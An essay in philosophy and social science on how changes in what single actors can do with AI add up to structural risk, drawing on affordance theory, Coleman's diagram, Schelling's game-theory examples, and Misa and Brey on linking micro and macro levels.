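# From individual affordances to population-level incentives: how effects on single actors add up

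## Affordances, technological mediation and structural risk

An affordance is a possibility for action that an object or setting gives to a particular actor. For example, a pen lets a person who can write leave a note. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word, and designers, organisational researchers and writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted it. Structural risk is a much newer term from AI governance. It means risk that arises because a technology changes the environment and incentives under which people, firms and states make decisions, even if nobody misuses the technology and it works as intended.

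Arguments about structural risk often begin with a small change in what a single actor can do. For example, a company can now automate a task that used to need staff, or a navy can follow submarines that used to be hard to find. The arguments end with claims about whole markets, arms races or public trust, but quite a lot has to happen before a change for one actor has effects on that scale.

### Affordances and their actualisation

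Gibson (1979), in *The Theory of Affordances*, defined affordances as what the environment offers an animal, whether for benefit or injury. For example, people build stairways into steep slopes so that they can walk up and down, but whether a person can climb a step depends on the size of their legs. A riser that an adult climbs easily can stop a toddler. Determining whether someone can climb a step therefore requires measuring their legs as well as the riser. Gibson concluded that physical measurement of the object alone cannot capture an affordance.

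In *Perceiving affordances*, Warren (1984) studied stair climbing in three laboratory experiments that varied riser height in relation to leg length. He used a biomechanical model to predict the highest riser people would judge climbable, and measurements of the energy spent climbing to predict which riser they would prefer by sight. People judged correctly which stairs they could climb, and their judgements varied with their leg length.

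This is the main reason most later writers treat an affordance as a relation. If climbability belonged to the staircase alone, it would be the same for everyone. It also doesn't exist only in the climber's mind. Gibson illustrated this with a postbox, which affords letter-posting to anyone who can write a letter in a community with a postal system, even when that person has nothing to post.

Theorists still disagree about the exact definition of an affordance. Koutamanis (2025) lists several versions, including Thomas Stoffregen's, in which affordances are properties of the whole system of animal and environment, and Anthony Chemero's, in which they are relations between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. A rival school defines an affordance as a disposition of the object, like the fragility of glass, but pairs it with a matching ability in the animal, so this definition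 also depends on the actor. The design theorist Donald Norman moved furthest from Gibson. Pan (2026) explains in *Affordances Theory* that Norman counted what a user perceives as possible, so a button that looks pressable has an affordance even if pressing it does nothing.

Gibson excluded needs from the concept of an affordance, but researchers who study technology in use have tended to include them. Pan's summary of the theory lists needs and goals alongside abilities. The options of a firm or a ministry are hard to describe without mentioning what it is trying to do. In this broader sense, an affordance is a possibility for action that arises from the relation between an object's features and an actor's abilities and goals. The same tool therefore offers different possibilities to different actors. For example, a model that writes software opens different possibilities for a shop with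 no programmers than for a bank with thousands.

An affordance is also only a possibility until actors turn it into a result, a process called actualisation. They have to notice the affordance, decide to use it, learn how, pay for it and carry it through. Pan gives the example of a hidden door in a panelled room, which anyone could walk through but only people who know where it is will. Most affordances are never actualised. A telephone can be thrown across a room, for example, but people rarely throw one. So evidence that a technology makes an action possible is not evidence that anybody takes that action, let alone that most people do.

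Gibson implied that an affordance either exists or does not. As Pan notes, this leaves no room for a staircase that a person can climb only with great effort because it is steep or slippery. This gap matters for technology because new technologies often make something that was already possible cheaper or quicker.

Technological mediation, a related idea from the philosophers Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, is the way a technology in use shapes what people perceive, do and value. For example, a driver who used to watch for signs and landmarks and keep a rough map of the town in her head starts using a navigation app. She now perceives the town as a series of turns and a predicted arrival time. She drives down side streets she had never heard of, and she may come to resent a three-minute delay that she would once not have noticed. The affordance here is the new route. Mediation also covers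 the change in the driver, including what she cares about. In this basic form, though, the idea still describes only one person, one device and the world around them.

### The structural perspective

The standard source for structural risk is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's (2019) short Lawfare article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which objects to the habit of sorting the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In misuse, a person uses the system unethically, for instance to make fake video for political disruption. This division draws attention to the last step in the chain of causes, and so to remedies for that step, such as better engineering or punishing the culprit.

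Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse and accident perspectives from the structural one by asking what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently. Analysts who focus on misuse or accidents expect that a better-motivated user or a more careful engineer would have made harm much less likely, while structural analysts start by assuming that in many situations the risk would have stayed about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

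They propose a set of questions to ask about any technology:

- Does it blur the difference between defensive and offensive actions?
- Does it produce capabilities that have both civilian and harmful uses and that spread easily?
- Does it increase uncertainty or misunderstanding?
- Does it open new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance?
- Does it make competition look more like a contest in which the winner takes everything?

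These questions concern the situation that several actors are in, rather than what a single user can do. A person could know everything about an AI system's features and still be unable to answer them.

AI and structure can influence each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI improved data collection and processing enough for a state to find its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. The war that followed need not involve AI. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They also mention economic effects, such as AI increasing returns to scale, which would favour large companies and could lead to monopoly.

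Structure can also change what people do with AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Its sensors had detected her early enough for the emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The case is a good example of incentives at work, but a less clear example of structural risk, because one different decision, leaving the system on, would have prevented this death. The structural claim has to be about the wider pattern, that other teams under the same pressure would probably have compromised safety in some other way.

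The example closest to the pure case is the First World War, which European railways helped to cause, according to one prominent interpretation. Armies had to mobilise by rail and the timetables interlocked, so governments faced a fast, all-or-nothing decision about whether to mobilise. Many scholars think that defensive decisions and uncertainty largely produced the war, and such a system would have made both more dangerous. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. They offer the case as an illustration, and it shows only the form of the claim. Railways gave each general staff the ability to move an army quickly, but the pressure to move first arose because neighbouring countries had railways too.

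### How later definitions differ

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that structural risk is primarily a way of looking at any risk, rather than a third category alongside accidents and misuse, as the 2019 article might suggest. Taking the structural view means examining incentives that make even competent and well-meaning actors more likely to do harmful things, an idea they equate in a footnote with Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic processes". On this view, it makes sense to ask how important structural causes are to a given danger, but not what share of the danger from AI is structural. In the comments below the post, one of the two later doubted even this, writing that the abstraction was mostly unnecessary and that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three.

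Kilian (2024), by contrast, widens the term in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*. In the May 2025 revision, Kilian defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise as people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system, including chains of reciprocal events, incentive structures and asymmetries of power. Kilian sorts these risks by whether a social structure or the AI system comes first. A social structure comes first when a race between companies leads one of them to release an untested model, while the AI system comes first when it makes a biological weapon easier to design. Kilian adds harmful feedback loops as a separate category, but admits that it can be hard to tell which came first.

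This definition is so broad that it is hard to say what it excludes. A terrorist with a bioweapon is a clear case of misuse, but it also counts as structural here. The paper is more useful on how individual effects add up, because Kilian maps trust, power and incentives at every level from the individual to the global. One entry links individuals' growing dependence on AI, which reduces their agency and variety of choice, to a worldwide shift in power, but the map doesn't explain how one leads to the other. Kilian reasonably proposes using simulations to study how such effects move between levels, and acknowledges in doing so that this work remains to be done.

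*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report with Dafoe among its many authors, gives two definitions of structural risk that do not quite match. The extended abstract describes harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, which changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented. This extends the 2019 test to AI systems as agents. Later, the report defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, and whose causes act over a long enough time that people could, in principle, counteract them.

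A case can fit one definition without fitting the other. In the nuclear example, no single government's restraint may be enough to remove the danger, so it fits the extended abstract. Whether it fits the later wording depends on when one starts counting, since submarines might become easier to find over many years, while a crisis might leave leaders only days. The examples that Shah and colleagues give for the slower definition broaden it further. One is that AI companions may distract people from more genuine relationships. That could happen to one person alone, with no interaction between agents. If it happened to a hundred million people, the total harm would be very large, but possibly just the same harm repeated for each person. By contrast, another of their examples is that a society's values might become fixed if everybody relied on the same AI assistant for important moral decisions.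 That harm arises because everyone does the same thing, so no study of one user would reveal it.

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their technical programme because these risks often need new norms or institutions, and each may need its own approach. In an earlier comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, lead author Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling a problem "structural" locates it in the structure. The DeepMind report's overview of risks similarly describes structural harms as those for which no single agent is at fault.

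### From one actor to a population

Most of these definitions use the idea of an incentive, and many of the arguments built on them also need the idea of an equilibrium. An incentive is the difference in payoff to an actor between two available actions. The payoff can be money, time, safety or votes. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no actor gains by changing its own action while the others keep theirs, though the pattern need not be good for anybody.

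A driver with a navigation app shows how an affordance differs from an incentive and an equilibrium. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes and a side street takes 15. The app gives her a new option, and the five minutes she would save are her incentive to use it. If she is the only one with the app, she saves five minutes every morning. If every driver in town has it, traffic moves from the main road to the side street until both take, say, 19 minutes. This is an equilibrium because no driver gains by switching routes. Each driver now saves one minute instead of five, and the side street's residents have traffic jams on their street. Predicting the 19 minutes would require knowing how many drivers use the app and how quickly each road clogs, and neither is a fact about the app's effect on a single driver.

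Gibson wrote that "behavior affords behavior" and thought that the social sciences elaborate this basic fact. He also remarked that humans, in making life easier for themselves, had made it harder for most other animals. His theory therefore allows one actor's conduct to be part of another's environment. But it does not explain what happens when thousands of actors respond to each other at once, and Pan still lists the individual as its unit of analysis. The step from effects on single actors to an effect on a whole population of them is called aggregation. The theory leaves open how an affordance, which is a relation between an actor and an object, connects to a structural risk, which belongs to a population of firms, states or citizens.

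## The argument from easier actions to changed incentives, premise by premise

Writers on AI risk often cover aggregation in a few words. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, explains that systemic risks don't require any single AI system to behave badly, because they "emerge from collective dynamics". That phrase stands in for several separate claims. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

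1. AI makes an action easier for some actors.
2. Those actors notice the new possibility and can use it.
3. Their use of it, or the mere fact that they could use it, changes other actors' payoffs.
4. Those other actors respond by changing what they do.
5. The responses settle into a new stable pattern.
6. The new pattern is worse than the old one, and no single actor can reverse it.

Each of the six premises can seem likely even when it is unlikely that all six are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26%.

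### Objections to the premises

Whether AI makes a task easier has to be measured, because a tool that looks as if it should save time may not. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer over their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Those tools are now out of date, and METR thought it likely that developers were getting more of a speedup by early 2026 (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). METR also had trouble repeating the experiment, because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal probably made the speedup look smaller than it was. It also suggests that people can come to depend on a tool before anyone has reliably measured how much it helps them.

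Actors may also fail to take up a real possibility. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear weapons, notes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, and that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. The article also describes a life cycle in which people first overestimate how well a technology works and may later underestimate it. So some actors will adopt tools that don't work for them, and others will ignore tools that would have helped.

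The premise about other actors' payoffs has a gap, because an actor's payoff can change without changing its incentives. Suppose one firm's faulty product makes customers distrust the whole industry, and every firm loses the same amount of money whatever it does. Each firm's payoff has fallen, but the difference in payoff between its options has stayed the same, so it has no new incentive. For the argument to work, each firm's loss has to depend on what that firm chooses. Even then, the new incentive may be to take more care, as it would be for a firm that could win customers back by testing more carefully.

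Even if firms do change their behaviour, they may not be responding to each other. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI developers may drift toward failure through the kind of internal organisational dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters, even while completing every safety process. If so, rival companies could each become careless for internal reasons, and so could a company with no rivals. A fall in standards at every company at once would not tell us whether competition or internal drift was the cause.

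Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote a clearer statement of a response to rivals from Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. He thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed". This is a conditional intention, though, and both conditions would have to be met before the United States acted on it.

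Responses don't always settle, either. In the South Sea bubble of 1720, speculation in the shares of an English trading company spread widely, then collapsed as people lost trust in its directors and prospects. The boom never reached an equilibrium. The sociologist James Coleman uses the episode in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) as an example of individual actions that combine, feed back into further actions and combine again. An AI investment boom or a burst of automated fraud might pass in the same way. It could do great damage, but it would not be the lasting pattern that the argument predicts.

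Even if the responses settle, showing that the result is bad takes a further argument. The economist Thomas Schelling (1978), in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, remarks that a hanged man's body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, though nobody would say that the man is all right. An equilibrium can also be bad for the actors in it and good for everyone else, as when a price war hurts shops and helps shoppers, so an argument that a pattern is worse needs to specify who is worse off.

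It also matters who counts as a single actor. Perhaps no single firm can end a harmful pattern in its industry, but a legislature might end it with one law. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that countries have no such authority above them, which makes the international case harder. But they also cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as cases where states together held off a technology's destabilising effects, at least for a while. These agreements are consistent with the last premise, since each needed more than one state to act, but they show that a pattern need not be permanent just because no single state can reverse it.

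### Coleman's diagram

Coleman used a diagram to find missing steps in arguments of this kind. Its four points are laid out roughly like the outline of a boat. The first, at the top left, is a condition of society. One arrow goes down from it to an individual's situation, a second goes across to what the individual does, and a third goes up to an outcome for society.

Coleman's main example is Max Weber's thesis that Protestantism encouraged capitalism. Weber argued that Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values, that those values led them to break with tradition and treat work as a duty, and that this behaviour helped bring about a capitalist economy. Coleman complains that in *The Protestant Ethic* Weber is "almost totally silent" about the last step. Weber doesn't make clear whether the behaviour that mattered was that of workers, entrepreneurs or both, or how it combined to produce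 firms with jobs that people were willing to fill. Coleman makes a similar objection to theories that explain revolutions by the frustration of individuals, because even widespread frustration does not amount to the organisation that a revolution requires.

The diagram fits the argument about AI quite well. The condition of society is that a new AI system is available. The individual's situation includes the affordances that the system offers, and affordance theory explains how these depend on the actor as well as the system. Actualisation is the step from having a possibility to acting on it. Mediation theory adds that using the system may change what the individual perceives and values. The aggregation gap is that neither theory explains the last arrow, from what individuals do to what happens in a market or an arms race.

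Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, adds an arrow from people's actions back to other people's situations. Without it, the diagram suggests that everyone acts once and then the outcome appears. The premises about changed payoffs and responses belong on this arrow.

Ylikoski's example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine US News, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Comparing schools used to be complicated, and the ranking made it easy for applicants with no legal expertise. Most deans at first thought the ranking incompetent and harmful, but once applicants relied on it, deans had to care about it and changed how their schools admitted students, spent money and advised graduates. Employers could then use the ranking to judge job applicants, which made a school's position matter even more to its students, and so to its dean.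 In the end the schools became more similar and competed harder for status.

In this example, an easier action for one group became an incentive for another. A study of applicants alone would have found that the ranking saved them effort, but would have missed its effect on the deans. The explanation works because it identifies each group, what that group wanted and how its behaviour affected the next group. The diagram shows where this information has to go but can't supply it. Coleman called the missing part the "rules of the game", and Ylikoski points out that Coleman never spelled out those rules, even for his own examples.

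### Three meanings of "adding up"

People use "adding up" for at least three different processes. The simplest is summing separate effects. Suppose ten million people use a spelling checker, each saves two minutes a week, and nobody else gains or loses anything. The total saving is 20 million minutes a week. A researcher could work this out by studying typical users one at a time and multiplying by the number of users. Coleman thinks social outcomes derive this directly from individual behaviour only "in isolated cases", and this is one of them. The total is large, but there is no structural effect because no incentive has changed.

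A real spelling checker might not be so harmless. If employers once treated a letter without mistakes as a sign of care, careful spellers lost an advantage when everyone's letters became correct. The outcome would then depend on interaction, meaning that the value of one person's choice depends on what others choose.

The standard example of interaction is a stadium where everyone stands to get a better view, and nobody sees any better than if all had stayed seated (Frank 2016, *Cash on the table*). An earlier version appears in a Harvard Crimson review (1977), which used a crowd standing on tiptoe at the circus to explain the economist Fred Hirsch's argument about status. Reisman (1990), in *Social Limits and Collective Action*, calls the underlying difficulty with goods like status Hirsch's "adding-up problem".

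Multiplying an individual effect by the number of people can give a badly wrong total. Suppose that standing tires a spectator's legs, a loss of 1, and improves the view, a gain of 2, but only if the others sit. A researcher who tested 40,000 spectators one at a time would correctly measure a net gain of 1 for each and predict a total gain of 40,000. If they all stand, nobody's view improves, but their legs still tire, so the crowd loses 40,000.

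An article on Mises Wire, a site that publishes free-market economics, replies that spectators can usually solve this problem themselves. After a few plays they notice that standing doesn't help, and a norm of staying seated develops. That seems plausible for a crowd that can see who is standing and complain. It is less plausible for the example in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, job applicants who buy expensive suits because their competitors do. When they all spend more, each applicant's chance of getting the job stays the same. The applicants may never meet, so it would be hard for them to agree to stop.

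Selection is different because it can change a population without changing anybody's behaviour. Suppose five of ten firms test their products carefully and five don't. If three of the careful firms go bankrupt because testing is expensive, the share of careless firms rises from a half to five in seven, even though no firm noticed a new possibility or responded to a rival. Selection can therefore produce a bad pattern even if the premises about noticing and responding are false, but a claim that it has done so needs separate evidence about which firms fail and why.

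### The weapon that nobody fires

A weapon that could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike may change how every rival behaves, even if nobody ever fires it. This is a harder case because there would then be no uses to add up. Selection doesn't explain much either, since there are few nuclear states and they rarely disappear.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explains the logic with the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, perhaps out of the same fear.

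Schelling then turns this into a game between two countries. Peace is worth 1 to each, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and attacking simultaneously is worth 0. Both countries therefore prefer peace. He adds a known probability that each will attack anyway, through error or irrationality. If that probability is 20% for both, neither chooses to attack, but if it is 80% for both, they both do. Their choice changes at 50%, so small changes in the probability that stay below that level don't affect what either country chooses.

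In a footnote, Schelling works out a case where a country is better off with less ability to attack. One country has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally and the other has a 20% chance. The steadier country then prefers to attack first, its rival knows this, and both end up with a payoff of 0. If the steadier country couldn't launch a surprise attack, it would have no reason to strike first, and both could do better than 0. In this case the ability to attack by surprise harms the country that has it, which we couldn't tell from a description of that ability alone.

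The weapon may change adversaries' incentives even if it does not work. AI might help states to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, but RAND (2018), an American research organisation, concluded from workshops that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. China may be a partial example of a state responding to weapons that nobody has used. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) draws on Chinese-language sources and finds that strategists there increasingly believe American non-nuclear capabilities threaten China's nuclear forces. It concludes that China is changing its military posture to protect its ability to strike back. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that experts disagree about whether such perceived threats or revisionist political aims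 explain China's nuclear expansion. The sources are good evidence that Chinese strategists fear these weapons, but weaker evidence that the weapons caused the build-up.

### A game between two firms

A small game shows why it isn't enough to know that an action has become easier. Two firms each decide whether to test a product or rush it out untested. Each firm starts with earnings of 6. A firm that rushes gains 3, minus the cost of the effort, *c*, and its rival loses 4. The table gives one firm's earnings as AI makes rushing easier and *c* falls.

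| Cost of rushing (*c*) | Both test | It rushes, rival tests | It tests, rival rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

At a cost of 5, whatever its rival does, a firm earns less by rushing than by testing, so both test and earn 6. When the cost falls to 4, rushing is easier but still earns less, so both firms keep testing. At a cost of 1, whatever its rival does, a firm earns more by rushing. Both rush and earn 4 instead of 6, so they are worse off even though rushing has become easier for each of them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

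Both firms start rushing when the cost, *c*, falls below 3, because rushing adds 3 − *c* to a firm's own earnings. At a cost of 2.9, they earn only 2.1 each. If the cost falls to zero, they earn 5 each, which is still less than the 6 they started with. Making rushing easier therefore has no effect at first, then causes a sudden loss, and then steadily raises both firms' earnings.

Whether the firms lose depends on how much they harm each other. If a rival's rushing reduced a firm's earnings by 2 instead of 4, both firms would still rush at a cost of 1, but they would earn 6, the same as before. If a rival's rushing did no harm, they would earn 8. In all three versions, a researcher who studied one firm would find that it gains 2 by rushing. Knowing that an action has become easier is therefore not enough to predict whether the pattern will change or whether anyone will gain from it. Schelling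 (1971) similarly found "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results" in models of how people sort themselves into neighbourhoods.

The game also reaches its bad outcome without either firm responding to the other. A rival's decision to rush lowers a firm's payoff by 4 whether that firm tests or rushes, so the firm's own incentive to rush is still 3 − *c*. Each firm would therefore rush even if it didn't know the other existed, though an observer might call this a race.

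A small change to the rules makes each firm's best choice depend on what the other does. Suppose a firm loses the 4 only if it tests while its rival rushes, because customers go to whoever releases first. If testing costs 4, two firms that test earn 6 each, and a firm that rushed alone would earn 5, so neither has a reason to start. But if one firm does rush, the other earns 2 by testing and 5 by rushing, so it rushes too. Both firms testing and both firms rushing are now equilibria at the same testing cost, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Economists' threshold models extend this idea to large groups.

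## Whether philosophy of technology can move from one user to a whole society

Historians and philosophers of technology debated the aggregation gap, though not under that name, long before anyone wrote about structural risk from AI. They asked whether technology shapes society or society shapes technology, and their answers depended on the scale at which they studied the question.

### Misa on scale

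The historian Thomas Misa's essay *How Machines Make History* compares how several academic fields see technology's role in history. Business historians tended to think that technology had determined the structure of modern companies, while labour historians described workers who blunted, altered or refused the machines that managers tried to introduce. Misa mainly argues that the scale of a study matters more than its field. Historians who take a macro perspective, studying whole industries or periods, give machines a causal role in history. Misa finds no such role in micro studies of particular people and workplaces, and thinks there can't be one.

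This observation is about historians, so it doesn't show which of them are right. The macro historians may have found an effect too spread out to see in one workshop, or they may have found it only because they left out the workers who fought back.

Both groups could also be right. Suppose an industry has 100 workshops, and managers in each have a 60% chance of getting a new machine past the workers. A labour historian who studies one workshop will find a struggle that could have gone either way. A business historian who counts the machines across the industry will almost always find them in 50 to 70 workshops, and may conclude that their spread was inevitable. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 article on structural risk, likewise thinks that flexibility at a small scale can coexist with determinism at a large one.

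But this calculation only works if the workshops don't affect each other. If workers everywhere copy the result of the first strike, the machine will end up in nearly every workshop or in hardly any, even though the chance for each workshop is still 60%. A historian who knew the odds in every workshop would also need to know how the workshops affect each other to predict what will happen to the industry.

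Misa's later paper, *Findings follow framings* (2009), treats the problem as one of method. Studies at different scales give contradictory results, so researchers should say which scale they are using and work out how to move between scales. A blog review, The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, summarises a chapter in which Misa recommends the "meso" level, meaning institutions "between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state". This is sensible advice about where to look. In the workshop example, a trade union that spreads news of the first strike would be a good place to start, but a researcher would still have to explain how that news changed what workers did.

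### Brey's four ways of linking levels

Brey (2003), in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology*, blames much of the difficulty on a split between two fields that each treat the other's subject as a black box. Technology studies examines in detail how particular devices, such as the bicycle or the fluorescent lamp, came about and what they did. Modernity theory examines the features that set modern societies apart, such as capitalism and bureaucracy.

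Brey searched book titles in 2001 and found that, of many hundreds containing the word "modernity", fewer than a handful also mentioned technology or a close synonym. Theorists of modernity who do discuss technology often treat it very loosely. The sociologist Anthony Giddens, for example, argues that "expert systems" detach social relations from their local setting. He counts cars, road junctions, buildings and railways as expert systems, but hardly explains how any of them has this effect.

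Micro studies have the opposite weakness. A historian can describe the Victorian men who rode high-wheeled bicycles, but Brey thinks explaining why the bicycles attracted them probably requires an account of masculine culture at the time. People in modern societies also deal with each other through very large systems, such as banking, energy and communications networks, which a study of a few people and one device will tend to miss.

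Misa complained that macro theories assume too much rationality and order, and so become deterministic. Brey agrees that most of them do, but denies that they have to. A large structure can limit what people do without determining it. This seems right, and most writers on structural risk also need it to be true, since they say that competition makes careless behaviour more likely, and few would say that it makes such behaviour certain.

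Brey's most useful idea is that "micro" and "macro" mix up size and abstraction. One thing is larger than another if it can contain it, as a market contains firms, and more abstract if it is more general, as "parent" is more general than "mother". Larger things are often more abstract, but not always. "The modern self" is more abstract than the protest marches at George W. Bush's inauguration but smaller, because the marches contained many modern selves. Internet advertising is a kind of advertising, which is more abstract, and a part of the economy, which is larger.

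Since an explanation can move up or down in either size or abstraction, Brey arrives at four ways of linking levels:

| Link | How it explains | Brey's example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Explains something large by its smaller parts | The behaviour of a market as the product of what individuals do |
| Subsumption | Explains something small by a larger pattern that contains it | The bicycle firm Raleigh varies its products because the whole economy is moving away from standardised mass production |
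| Deduction | Applies knowledge of a general type to a specific case | A health-care regulator behaves as theories of bureaucracy predict |
| Specification | Studies something general through its specific forms | Manuel Castells compares different kinds of East Asian business network |

A single study may need several of these. Paul Rosen wanted to know why manufacturers kept changing the design of mountain bikes, and used the geographer David Harvey's theory that capitalism had moved from mass production to more flexible methods. As Brey describes it, Rosen first needed deduction to show that the constant redesign was a case of product differentiation, which Harvey's theory covers. Rosen also needed subsumption to place the bicycle advertisements within a wider pattern of fashion and function in the economy. To connect the small study to the large theory, Rosen analysed the cycle industry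 and its advertising at several levels in between.

### Generalising is different from aggregating

Brey's scheme exposes an easy mistake about AI, which is to treat a finding about individuals as a finding about the society they belong to. Suppose researchers test a persuasive chatbot on 10,000 randomly chosen voters, one at a time, and it changes the votes of 3% of them. This would be good evidence about voters in general but much weaker evidence about an election, because the changes might cancel out if both parties used chatbots, and the total might be well above 3% if the persuaded voters then persuaded their friends. Testing a million voters separately wouldn't help, because a bigger sample gives a more reliable finding about the typical voter, while an election also depends on how voters affect each other.

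Deduction and specification can't solve this problem, since they only make a claim more or less general. Subsumption does relate different scales, but it goes from the larger to the smaller. For example, the claim that Uber's engineers switched off the emergency braking because of competitive pressure explains one decision by a wider pattern, so it needs separate evidence that the pattern exists.

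The remaining link, decomposition, is the only one that explains a whole by its parts. In two sentences on it, Brey states that a market's behaviour is the product of individual behaviour, but doesn't explain how to work out one from the other. For the drivers with navigation apps, working out the combined effect also required facts about the roads.

So the four links are a classification, not a theory of aggregation. Brey might agree, since he calls the micro-macro problem one of the great unsolved problems of social science, with "no recipe, no method, and few inspiring exemplars". The classification is still useful because it shows which step an argument has skipped.

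### Mediation theory's single user

Postphenomenology, the school of Ihde and Verbeek, is open to the same charge, because each of the four basic relations Ihde described between people and technology involves only one person. *System-Phenomenology* (Dameski, Spahn and colleagues, 2024) lists them as embodiment, hermeneutic, alterity and background relations. A person looks through glasses almost as if they were part of her body (embodiment), reads the temperature off a thermometer (hermeneutic), deals with a cash machine as if it were a clerk (alterity), and forgets about the central heating (background).

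Dameski and colleagues give two reasons why postphenomenology starts with the individual. The school grew out of phenomenology, which in Edmund Husserl's version begins with one person's stream of consciousness. Many theories also treat individuals as the basic building blocks of everything social, and starting with them keeps the analysis manageable. This starting point is a deliberate part of the method. Robert Rosenberger and Verbeek write in their guide to the field, quoted in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, that postphenomenology "always takes the study of human-technology relations as its starting point".

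The philosopher Arzroomchilar, one of the critics whom Dameski and colleagues discuss, argues that this method can't analyse how technology affects collective behaviour. Arzroomchilar adds that it gives too little attention to politics, and that it misses what a technology could have become because it studies only the technology's present form. The argument about collectives rests on two cases, online polarisation and Galileo's telescope.

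In the polarisation case, people use filters and personalised feeds to avoid views they dislike. They then talk mostly to people who agree with them, and such groups tend to become more extreme, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued. Arzroomchilar accepts that postphenomenology can describe part of this. For example, if 10% of the public hold an opinion but 90% of the posts in a user's feed support it, the feed makes a small minority look like a large majority. Mediation theory is about this kind of change in how one person perceives the world. But the group's move to a more extreme position happens between its members, so Arzroomchilar thinks that a study of each member's experience will miss some of it.

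The telescope affected even people who never used one. Galileo saw mountains on the Moon through his, and a postphenomenologist can describe how the instrument changed his experience. Later generations learned from books that they lived in an infinite universe, though most had never looked through a telescope. The French sociologist Bruno Latour suggests that this belief still affects politics, because people who think of the world as infinite may feel free to keep extracting resources and discarding waste.

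The telescope is good evidence that a theory of technology should cover people other than the user. Most arguments about structural risk also need such a theory, because they depend on one actor's new ability changing another actor's situation. The telescope is weaker evidence about aggregation. Tracing a belief from Galileo to a textbook to a politician doesn't show how many people now hold it or what they do together as a result. Latour's claim about resources is also very hard to test. People cut down forests and exhausted mines long before Galileo, so we would need some reason to think they would have been more careful without him.

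### Actor-network theory and the denial of levels

Arzroomchilar proposes to fix the problem by borrowing from actor-network theory, which Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed. The theory treats both people and things as actors and explains events by the connections between them. Brey retells Latour's example of a hotel that attaches heavy weights to its room keys so that guests will leave them at the desk. Latour calls this delegation, because the manager has in effect given a piece of metal the job of asking each guest to return the key.

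In Arzroomchilar's description of a polarised group, some like-minded people gather in an encrypted chat and look for recruits in similar groups. Leaders teach the recruits through podcasts and online courses, and forbid them to join rival groups. Because some recruits would disobey, the leaders also block outside material, which delegates the rule to the software. The members gradually take on a new identity, and their ties become harder to break.

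This account of how such a group might form is plausible and includes connections that a study of one user would leave out. But it doesn't explain why some groups become extreme while others with the same software argue, lose interest or split. It also gives no way to estimate how many such groups a society will have. Most of the explanation comes from Sunstein's claim about like-minded discussion, which would explain just as much without the vocabulary of actor-network theory.

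A committed actor-network theorist might reply that the question is badly put, because there are no separate levels to connect. On this view, a government is a longer and more durable set of connections between officials, buildings, files, phones and laws, rather than a higher kind of thing than a citizen. These connections produce "society", so society can't be used to explain them. Arzroomchilar borrows only the method of following actors and their connections, and says we need not accept this whole picture of the world.

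Denying levels has some appeal because anyone who says that "the market" or "the race" made a company do something must then show how. The earlier explanation of the law school rankings does this.

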